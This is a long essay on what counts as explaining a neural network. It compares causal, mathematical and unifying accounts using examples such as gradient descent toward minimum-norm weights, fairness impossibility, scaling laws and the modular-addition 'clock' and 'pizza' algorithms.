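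His own solution relies on the order in which a program executes. The data come before training, and training comes before the model processes a new input. Within a run, earlier steps supply the values that later ones use. In our two-neuron network, changing neuron B changes the output, but overwriting the output does not change B. This solution gives the right direction and applies to any computer that runs the program.

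However, it fits badly with the first of his two reasons for calling a model mathematical. A function only pairs inputs with outputs, so it has no steps and no order. Programs that compute the same function may carry out different steps in different orders. Only the program has an order, so only his second reason, which is about software, can supply a direction. Buijsman also suggests that the direction could come from the causal links between steps when a computer runs the program. If so, his account leaves causes out of the model but still needs them to determine what explains what.

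### Why training arrives at one solution among many

A small example shows how causes and mathematics can divide the work. A model multiplies its two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its only training example has inputs 1 and 2, and the correct output is 5. It fits the example perfectly whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2), but they can give different outputs for new inputs. For the inputs 2, 1, these three pairs give 10, 7 and 4.

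We now train the model by gradient descent, the method of small corrections we used earlier to adjust neuron B's weight. Both weights start at zero. If e is the amount by which the output falls short of 5, the squared error falls at a rate of 2e as w₁ rises and 4e as w₂ rises. With a step size of 0.05, each step therefore adds 0.1e to w₁ and 0.2e to w₂.

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Output | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
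| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 4.375 | 0.625 |

The weights approach (1, 2) because every step changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁. Weights that start at zero must therefore stay on the line w₂ = 2w₁, which meets the line of perfect solutions only at (1, 2). The two lines are perpendicular, so (1, 2) is also the perfect solution closest to zero, called the minimum-norm solution.

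This model has the weights (1, 2) rather than (3, 1) because someone started the weights at zero and trained them by gradient descent, which is a causal explanation. Had the weights started at (3, 0), they would have ended at (3.4, 0.8), because training keeps 2w₁ − w₂ at its initial value of 6. Had they started at zero but the training rule always changed both weights by the same amount, they would have ended at about (1.67, 1.67). Anyone can check these claims by running the program.

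If we ask instead why gradient descent from zero never settles on any other solution, the explanation is mathematical. A step size of 0.1 reaches (1, 2) in a single step, whereas 0.05 halves the remaining distance at each step. Someone who knew every number in both runs could still think it a coincidence that they ended in the same place. The line w₂ = 2w₁ shows that it is no coincidence, just as the doughnut does for the pendulums.

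So the explanation is both causal and mathematical, and the two parts depend on each other. The geometry applies only because someone chose that starting point and that training rule. Without the geometry, a person would have to run the program again to find out what would happen from each new starting point.

The argument extends to any model that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, if its weights start at zero and outnumber the training examples. It does not apply directly to deep networks, because the direction of each correction in a deep network depends on the other weights and changes during training.

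### A limit that no model can escape

Buijsman's clearest example of explanation by constraint is a theorem about fairness, which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016. Suppose a model estimates each person's probability of carrying a disease, and 20% of women but only 10% of men are carriers. We might want three things:

- The estimates are not too high or too low overall for either sex.
- Carriers get the same average estimate whether they are women or men.
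- Non-carriers also get the same average estimate in both sexes.

Let a be the average estimate for carriers and b the average for non-carriers. If p is the proportion of carriers in a group, and the estimates for that group are right on average, then

p = pa + (1 − p)b, and so p ÷ (1 − p) = b ÷ (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the same for both sexes, so p must be the same too. But p is 20% for women and 10% for men, so no model can satisfy all three conditions unless it is perfect, with a = 1 and b = 0, in which case the first equation holds for any p. For example, if a is 0.6 and b is 0.1, the average estimate for women is 0.2, which is correct, but the average for men is 0.15, which is 50% too high.

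The theorem explains why a developer who repairs one kind of unfairness may find that another has appeared. Whether the developer changes the training data or fixes a faulty circuit, no repair can satisfy all three conditions unless it makes the model perfectly accurate. The developer can also use the theorem to answer what-if questions. For example, the conflict would disappear if carriers were equally common in both sexes. No experiment on one network's activations could establish the theorem, because it covers every possible model.

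The theorem does not explain why a particular model overestimates the risk for men instead of treating carriers of the two sexes differently. To explain that, we would have to look at how its developers trained it and on what data. Buijsman also admits that the order of execution does not give the mathematical explanation its direction, because the theorem is not about the steps of any program. He accepts that different explanations may get their direction from different sources.

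### An elegant explanation that failed a what-if test

Buijsman's other example is the information bottleneck, which Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby used in 2017 to explain why large networks do well on new data when they have enough parameters to memorize their training examples. The theory measures how much information a layer's activations T carry about the input X and about the correct answer Y. The ideal layer keeps what it needs to predict Y and discards the rest, which means making the following quantity as small as possible:

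I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

Here I is the amount of information two variables share, and β sets the weight given to accurate prediction relative to compression. Any method of prediction faces this mathematical trade-off. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed that their networks first gained information about both the input and the answer, then lost information about the input while still predicting well. They proposed that this second phase, compression, keeps a network from relying on accidental details of its training examples.

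Buijsman reads this both as an explanation by constraint and as an answer to a what-if question, because without the compression phase, networks would have relied much more on those details. Andrew Saxe and colleagues tested the link in 2018 and found that it does not hold in general. They saw compression in networks whose neurons use a function that flattens out at both ends. As the weights grow, these neurons' activations bunch together at the two extremes, which registers as a loss of information. Networks with the more common function, which only sets negative totals to zero, mostly showed no compression phase, and some of them did just as well on new data.

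The mathematics of the trade-off still held after these experiments, but the causal claim that real networks owe their success to compression during training did not hold up. An explanation by constraint needs evidence that the constraint produces the result, and for the bottleneck that evidence could only come from changing the networks and observing the effects.

In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) still found no satisfactory explanation of why deep networks do well on new data. He expects an eventual explanation to be statistical, and thinks it may also have to include facts about the kinds of data on which networks succeed. Other theorems in this area explain less than they seem to. Roughly, one shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. This explains how networks can do so many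 things, but not why training finds weights that do them.

### Do both kinds of explanation fail?

In *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, Grimsley argues that causal explanations of deep networks fail, and that non-causal ones are more promising, although most of them fail too. The case against causal explanations begins with attention weights, which some researchers had taken to show which words mattered to a network's judgement of a film review. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found other attention weights that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" but left the network's score unchanged. In Grimsley's view, even this test rests on too strong an assumption, because a deep network has so many interconnected neurons that nobody can change one without disturbing the others, and so nobody can discover what depends on what.

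This is mistaken about single activations, which a program can overwrite cleanly. The changes that follow are the effects the researcher wants to measure. Nobody can take in all the dependencies in a large network, but this counts equally against Grimsley's preferred alternatives. One of them, a non-causal version of the what-if theory, needs the same facts about what depends on what.

Grimsley's doubt about mathematical explanations is more serious, because the mathematics of a network alone does not tell us what its numbers correspond to. In 1735 Euler considered whether anyone could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Nobody could, because each of the town's four areas of land had an odd number of bridges. A walker leaves an area as often as she enters it, unless her walk starts or ends there, so such a walk is possible only if at most two areas have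 an odd number. We can easily see which parts of the town this mathematics describes. But when we ask how a network tells strawberries from bananas, we also want to know which differences between the fruits its numbers correspond to. The minimum-norm example has the same gap, since it explains why the weights are 1 and 2 but not what the inputs measure.

Räz draws a more hopeful conclusion from the variety of explanations. He classifies them by what they explain and what they use to explain it. One explanation might use a model's weights to account for a single output, while another uses the training method to account for the model's behaviour as a whole. He thinks there are several kinds of explanation of learned models. Philosophers have not agreed on a single theory of explanation for the rest of science either. Räz warns that this does not show that explanations of learned models must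 be just as varied, but he takes the practical lesson that an account of a model is not necessarily good because it fits somebody's theory of explanation.

If anything could count as an explanation, though, the word would mean very little. Räz hopes for a limited list of reasonable questions about models, with a limited set of acceptable answers to each, but he says nobody has written one. The what-if test could help decide what belongs on the list. The fairness theorem correctly implies that the conflict would vanish if carriers were equally common in both sexes, whereas the compression theory wrongly implied that networks without a compression phase would do badly on new data.

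## Can a few general laws make models intelligible?

The fairness theorem applies to every model. Some philosophers think this kind of breadth is what gives people understanding, whether the premises are about causes, mathematics or anything else. Michael Friedman defended this view in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974). Every explanation ends in facts that are themselves unexplained, which philosophers call brute facts. Friedman argued that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of facts we have to accept as brute.

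Friedman's main example was the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey Newton's laws of motion. Without it, physicists would have to accept separate laws for how gases respond to pressure, how fast they leak through small holes and how much heat they absorb. The theory lets them derive all of these, at least approximately, from laws that also cover planets and falling stones. Friedman granted that the behaviour of molecules is no less mysterious in itself than the behaviour of gases, but the theory reduces the total number of mysteries.

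This thesis requires a way to count facts. Friedman counted laws rather than sentences, because "and" can join any two laws into a single sentence, and he included only laws that nobody can split into parts with separate evidence. By his definition, a premise explains its consequences if adding it to a list of them lowers the count.

Philip Kitcher found a flaw in this definition in 1976. Suppose a premise consists of two laws, each with its own evidence. Both laws follow from the premise, so both are already on the list, and adding their combination cannot lower the count. Under this definition, then, only a single law that cannot be split can explain anything. Yet physicists need both the gas law and the conservation of energy to explain how the pressure of a gas falls when it expands without gaining or losing heat.

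### Counting patterns of argument

In his own theory, published in 1981 and expanded in 1989, Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is an argument with letters in place of some of its words, plus instructions for filling in the letters and a note of which lines are premises and which follow from them. For example: object O is *h* metres high, the sun is at angle *a*, and light travels in straight lines, so O's shadow is *h* ÷ tan *a* metres long.

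According to Kitcher, a derivation explains its conclusion only if it belongs to the best set of derivations, the one that reaches the most conclusions with the fewest patterns. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that it is hard to find arguments that fit them. Otherwise, one pattern could be used to derive any conclusion: "God wants P to be the case; whatever God wants comes about; therefore, P." Any sentence can replace P, so the pattern unifies nothing.

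Kitcher used this theory to account for why a flagpole's shadow does not explain its height. Suppose there are ten upright objects, six in sunlight and four in a dark shed. We then have ten heights and six shadow lengths to derive, or 16 facts in total.

| Patterns used | Number of patterns | Facts derived |
|---|---|---|
| Height from how someone made the object; shadow from height | 2 | 16 |
| The same two, plus height from shadow | 3 | 16 |
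| Height from shadow; shadow from height | 2 | 12 |

The first set is better because deriving heights from shadows either adds a pattern without adding conclusions or leaves out the objects in the shed. Similarly, a pattern for hexed salt adds nothing to the pattern chemists already use for all salt.

Kitcher took the radical view that causal claims are by-products of successful unification, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat unity as a sign that an account has found the real causes. For Kitcher, we say that the pole causes the shadow because the best set of derivations goes from poles to shadows, and children learn to talk this way from adults whose beliefs already reflect it. If he is right, understanding does involve knowing causes, but only because we get our causal claims from unification.

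### Unified without being explained

The shadow example depends on the four objects in the shed. In 1992 Eric Barnes described a case with no such imbalance. Newton's laws let astronomers derive the planets' later positions from their earlier ones, or the reverse. The two patterns of derivation are equally stringent and yield equally many conclusions, but nobody thinks that next year's positions explain this year's.

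Some neural networks have the same symmetry. If a layer loses no information, as Sutter and colleagues assume in their proof, its activations determine those of the layer before it, so derivations can run in either direction. Counting argument patterns can't show which direction is causal, but an intervention can, because overwriting the later layer leaves the earlier one unchanged. This is strong evidence against Kitcher's view that causal direction comes from unification.

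Woodward also objected that classification can unify without explaining. Someone who knows that an animal is a mammal can infer that it has a backbone, a heart and kidneys, and can repeat the inference for thousands of species, but this does not explain why any of them has a heart. His other objection was that Kitcher's theory counts only the most unified set of derivations as explanatory. A less unified theory would then explain nothing, even if it correctly describes how an outcome would change under many interventions.

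Victor Gijsbers went further in *Why Unification Is Neither Necessary Nor Sufficient for Explanation* (2007). He argued that unification is not sufficient because neither Kitcher's theory nor a rival version by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert solves the problems of the flagpole and the hexed salt. Kitcher's criterion even allows a fact to explain itself. He also argued that unification is not necessary, because some explanations disunify. For example, doctors understood diabetes better once they found that what they had treated as one disease was at least two, with different causes.

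A defender of Kitcher could reply that the two-disease account also yields more conclusions, such as which patients will die without insulin. These may outweigh the extra pattern. But Kitcher gave no rule for weighing patterns against conclusions, so it is hard to tell when an extra pattern is worth having unless we already know that it describes a real difference in causes.

### A pattern that fits every network

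Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, applies these ideas to ask whether people who use neural networks to forecast the weather thereby understand it. We can write a forecast as an argument that derives tomorrow's temperature and pressure from their current values and the network's function *f*, which specifies how later values depend on earlier ones. A conventional explanation uses the Navier–Stokes equations, which also describe fluids unrelated to the weather, whereas we have no reason to expect *f* to work for anything but the weather.

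The same form of argument fits any network if we change *f*. Beisbart considers this similarity too superficial to count as unification. In Kitcher's terms, the pattern is not stringent, since any function can take the place of *f*, just as any sentence can take the place of P.

The objection also applies to understanding the network itself. "It gave this output because of its weights and its input" is a single pattern that covers every output of every network. But anyone who uses it has to supply billions of new numbers for each network, and can derive nothing without a computer.

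Beisbart also discusses an apparent exception. In 2023 Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system, then searched for a formula that matched its internal values. They recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had assumed Newton's second and third laws.

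### Predicting a model's loss from its size

A law about networks would unify them more if it needed only one or two numbers from each. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published laws of this kind for language models in 2020. These laws predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that one computes the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then averaging the results.

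For models with enough data and training, the law for size was

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, L = 88,000^0.076, or about 2.38, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens is about 9%. Ten billion parameters would reduce the loss to about 1.99, and each doubling of N reduces it by about 5%. Similar laws relate loss to the amounts of data and computation.

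Such a law does what Friedman wanted, because it replaces a table of losses for models of different sizes with two constants. It is also stringent, since it predicts a precise number that could turn out wrong. And people can use it to answer what-if questions in Woodward's sense, because they can choose N. They can calculate what the loss would have been with twice as many parameters, then train another model to check.

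But a law can depend on conditions that nobody thought to vary. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind matched the training schedule to the amount of text, which the earlier experiments had not done, and found that model size and text should each grow about 3.2 times. Developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text.

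### A physics of training

Nobody yet knows why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent, according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Some researchers trace it to the structure of the data, such as how many dimensions the data vary in, but the architecture and training method may matter too. Simon and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic, because physicists also discovered the laws of Kepler and Boyle as bare regularities and only later derived them from something deeper. They present five lines of evidence that a theory of this kind is emerging for neural networks:

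- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, including networks that only multiply and add, and calculate the whole course of their training.
- Networks become simpler in certain limits. With infinitely many neurons in a layer, one can describe the population of neurons and ignore the individuals.
- Simple laws relate some large-scale quantities, as scaling laws do.
- Researchers can separate the effects of different training settings. With the right scheme, for example, they can tune the size of the training steps on a small network and use the same value for a much larger one.
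- Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The proposed theory, called learning mechanics, would describe how training moves a network's parameters, just as classical mechanics describes how forces move objects.

One of their examples shows how an empirical law becomes more useful once researchers know what lies behind it. Picture the loss as a valley, where the height of the ground is the loss and the position is the value of a weight. Training moves the weight downhill by a step size η times the slope. If the valley has a constant curvature *s*, a weight at distance *x* from the bottom is on a slope of *sx*, so one step takes it to

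x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom of the valley by −0.9, so the weight crosses the valley each time but gets closer to the bottom. With a curvature of 21, the multiplier is −1.1, and the weight moves further away with each crossing. The boundary is at a curvature of 2 ÷ η, where η is the step size, or 20 in this case.

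In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained networks on all their data at every step, the steepest curvature typically rose to about 2 ÷ η and stayed there. The calculation explains why that number is special, but in a valley of constant curvature the weight would fly off. Later work explained that this doesn't happen in a real network because the curvature varies from place to place, and growing swings push the weights towards flatter ground. So researchers can predict that if they halved the step size, the curvature would level off at about twice the value. They are less able to explain why the curvature rises in the first place, since no quantitative account yet covers realistic networks.

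This explanation is unifying because it applies to networks with very different architectures and tasks. It is also causal because it describes what each step does to the weights. The success of learning mechanics would therefore not show that unification can replace causal explanation.

Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability to support each other as physics and biology do, with learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology. The comparison also suggests that learning mechanics would leave out particular cases, because it deals mainly with averages over many weights and examples. It might explain why networks of a certain kind form features at all, but not why a paper label on an apple made CLIP misclassify it.

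### The break of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that can be used to test how far one can rely on a regularity whose causes are unknown. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of OpenAI's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure of progress. (A base model is a language model before the later stages of training that turn it into an assistant.) Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's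 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The old line had summarized more than three years of models, but extending it into 2026 would have given badly wrong predictions. Nothing in the line indicated when it would bend. This is expected of a trend over time, because the date does not cause a model's loss. In Woodward's terms, no intervention on the date would change the loss. The loss depends on what developers do, and the trend lasts only as long as they keep doing it at the same rate.

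The scaling laws may still have held. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which OpenAI's chart does not show. If a developer had been doubling its models' parameters every year, then under Kaplan's formula it would have to make them 2⁷ = 128 times larger to fit seven years of progress into one. So a big enough increase in scale could produce a sharp break in the trend while the law still held. Better training methods could do the same by changing the law's constants.

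Predicting what happens next requires a hypothesis about causes. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum user gw, proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. This fits the observation in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The same post reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and that the sample of code was small, but it expresses doubt that this accounts for the break.

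These hypotheses all fit the same 13 points but lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should fall more slowly once it has used up the stored research and spare computing power. If the measurements are at fault, a larger sample of code should make the break shrink or disappear. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. In that case the fast decline could continue.

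The loss also leaves out much of what people want to understand about a model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives their general capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan, whose team published the early scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Techkoll reports that METR's own capabilities index showed no break to match the one in the loss.

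Even where loss and ability are correlated, the law does not predict which abilities will appear. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, compared with about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. This reduction in loss raises the typical probability of the correct token from 37% to 47%. Nobody could have predicted from those percentages that the models with the lower loss would prove new theorems.

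### Several mechanisms for one ability

Perhaps unification would work better inside a single model, where one mechanism might account for a whole ability. Some findings encourage this hope. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in photographs, and in indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". That one feature unifies many facts about how the model responds to different inputs. The researchers also tested the feature's causal role by holding it at ten times its normal maximum and asking the model about its physical form. The model answered that it was the bridge.

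But a single ability may have several mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz review evidence that language models memorize passages word for word, learn which short sequences of words are common, and pick up rules of thumb based on shallow correlations. The models also develop compact circuits that capture a general principle, but the cruder mechanisms keep running in parallel with them.

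Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers using memorized answers for common sums such as 25 + 25, a rule of thumb that gets the last digit right, and a general procedure that works for most other pairs. "The model adds by carrying digits" would be a more unified account than a list of all three, and it would predict most of the answers. But it would be false for 25 + 25, and it wouldn't help explain why the model still gets that sum right after the general procedure is damaged.

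Finding the other two mechanisms would give researchers a disunifying explanation of the kind Gijsbers describes. They would have three patterns instead of one and would understand the model better. They could still look for unity within each mechanism, since a general procedure for addition covers thousands of sums. But first they would have to disable each mechanism in turn and see which answers change, to learn which sums it handles.

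## What does each kind of account explain about one small, fully analysed network?

A language model that adds numbers also does thousands of other things, which makes its arithmetic hard to isolate. Small networks that only add are much easier to analyse. Researchers have produced causal, mathematical and unifying accounts of them, so we can compare what each explains.

The task is addition modulo a fixed number, such as 113. As on a clock with 113 hours, we subtract 113 whenever a total reaches 113, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so its input did not indicate that 50 comes just after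 49.

The network grokked. It got every training pair right early on, but its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

### Adding by turning around a circle

Nanda and colleagues examined the trained weights and found that the network adds by rotation. Suppose we space the numbers evenly around a circle, so that each step is 360 ÷ 113, or about 3.19°. Then 100 sits at 318.6° and 50 at 159.3°, which add up to 477.9°. Subtracting a full turn, which is equivalent to subtracting 113, leaves 117.9°, the position of 37.

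The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles x and y with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 100 and 50, the first gives 0.75 × (−0.94) − (−0.66) × 0.35 = −0.47, which is the cosine of 117.9°. The network then has to compare the result with every possible answer. If z is the angle of a candidate answer, its score is

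cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

This equals 1 for the right answer and less for any other. On this circle, though, 38 would score 0.998, almost as much as 37. The network avoids such near-ties by using five circles at once. On the circle with frequency 14, for example, each step from one number to the next is 14 times as large. The others have frequencies 35, 41, 42 and 52. Here are the scores of three candidates for 100 + 50, if all five circles count equally:

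| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On frequency 14 alone, 45 is nearly indistinguishable from 37, but frequencies 35 and 52 count heavily against it.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. They also looked at what the neurons pass on to the output, where the account needs only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers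 equal probability.

The account therefore does well on Woodward's what-if test, and it helps to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues repeated their removals on copies of the network saved during training. Until about pass 1,400, the network memorized its training pairs and the five frequencies played no part. Their contribution then grew steadily until pass 9,400, but performance on unseen pairs stayed poor because the memorized answers still interfered. By pass 14,000 the memorized answers had largely gone. The likely cause is weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step, since the rotation method works with smaller weights than memorization does. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the networks never grokked. The jump in accuracy has a gradual cause, but nobody can use this account to predict when it will come.

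*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) goes further and argues that grokking only sharpens an algorithm that is already there. Its evidence includes networks that had failed to generalize because many of their training labels were wrong. These networks scored 0.40%, but idealized networks built from the wave patterns in their weights scored 95.8%. The idealized networks, however, had clean waves that the originals lacked. Like a successful probe, the result shows that the right pattern was present in the weights, but not that the network was making good use of it.

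### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described a second algorithm for the same task. They studied addition modulo 59 in two kinds of transformer and concluded that the ordinary kind uses the rotation method, which they called the clock. This method relies on trigonometric identities that require multiplying one input by the other. The other kind of transformer cannot adjust its attention, so it has no easy way to do this multiplication. It seemed to use a different method, which they called the pizza.

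The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. Doubling that angle gives 4, the correct sum. In general, the midpoint is

cos((x − y)/2) × (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2))

The first factor gives the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the inputs are opposite each other. The second points in the direction of half the sum. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums are 8 and 10. A network that uses this method should therefore give less confident answers when its inputs are nearly opposite, whereas the distance between the inputs should not affect a network that uses the clock method.

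Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention. When they restricted it to one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, because each circle has different opposite pairs and can compensate for the failures of the others. The ordinary transformer reached 100% accuracy with three circles.

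The contrast between clock and pizza networks may be less sharp than it seems. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to neurons in hundreds of trained networks, and in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In a true clock, these inputs would form points on a circle. In both kinds of network, the points instead filled a disc, as they do when a network averages its inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

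If they are right, Nanda and colleagues correctly identified the circles, the frequencies and the form of the final scores, but misplaced the step that combines the two inputs. Their removal tests could not have exposed this mistake, because both algorithms depend on the same frequencies and deleting a frequency would damage either one. A causal account can pass many demanding tests and still be wrong about a step that none of them isolates.

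### Why waves?

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit formulas for periodic weights that solve the task in a simple network. But other kinds of weights solve it too, so the formulas alone don't explain why training arrives at periodic ones.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, offer a mathematical answer. A network's margin on one pair of inputs is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. Its margin overall is the smallest of these. Anyone can enlarge a margin by scaling up the weights, so the comparison has to be between networks whose weights have the same total size. Their theorem has these assumptions:

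- The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron squares its total instead of setting negative totals to zero. There are no added constants.
- The modulus p is a prime greater than 2, and there are at least 4(p − 1) neurons.
- The total size of the weights is a particular measure that takes the length of each neuron's list of weights, cubes it and adds up the cubes.
- The margin covers all possible pairs, with none held back for testing.

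Under these conditions, in a network with the largest possible margin, each neuron's weights must follow a wave of a single frequency, and the network as a whole must use every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2. For p = 113, the theorem requires at least 448 neurons and all 56 frequencies.

This is an explanation by constraint, since it rules out every alternative at once, whatever path training takes. It applies to a real network only if training pushes that network towards a large margin, which is a causal claim. Some support for that claim comes from an earlier theorem, which shows that when the penalty on large weights is very small, the networks that do best on the training objective have nearly the largest possible margin. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network, but when Morwani and colleagues trained networks of the right form, the margins approached the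 predicted maximum and each neuron settled on a single frequency. With ordinary neurons and an ordinary penalty, the match was only approximate.

The theorem does not describe the network that Nanda and colleagues took apart. That network has attention, its neurons set negative totals to zero, and it uses five frequencies rather than 56. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved a result that makes the small number less surprising. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and weights them equally. With probability at least ρ, the right answer will beat every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score, provided that

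m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For an even chance of a lead of one tenth, four frequencies are enough when n is 113, and eight are enough when n is 11,300. McCracken and colleagues also found that one-layer networks use nearly all the frequencies when each number has its own fixed input, but only a few once the network can learn how to represent the numbers or has a second layer. They do not know why.

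Mathematics can also describe how a network changes during training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified two-layer network, that frequencies compete within each neuron. The frequency that starts out strongest and has the best-aligned input and output waves grows exponentially faster than the rest and comes to dominate. The proof answers the causal question of why one neuron ended up with frequency 14 and another with 52 by tracing the difference to the random starting weights. Different starting weights would have led to different frequencies.

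*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis describes the weights as combinations of waves from the outset. The analysis can explain which wave comes to dominate, but it assumes that waves are the right components to compare. As of October 2026, researchers could describe what a finished network does in more detail than they could explain why training produces waves.

### One algorithm for many networks

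A unifying account would cover more than one task. Addition modulo 113 forms a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that networks learn all groups in the same way. On their account, a network turns each of its two inputs into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the clock is a special case.

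This is the kind of unification Kitcher wanted, with one pattern of argument for many results. But Dashiell Stander and colleagues trained networks on rearrangements under the same conditions and described a different mechanism in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). This mechanism sorts the possible answers into cosets. In arithmetic modulo 6, for example, the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 3 form the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. The two inconsistent accounts of one model led Ayonrinde and Jaburi to look for criteria of a good explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues responded with a further mechanism in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) and tested it with formal proofs.

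McCracken and colleagues think cosets can unify the arithmetic networks as well. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets. This doesn't work directly for 113, which is prime and so can't be split into smaller factors.

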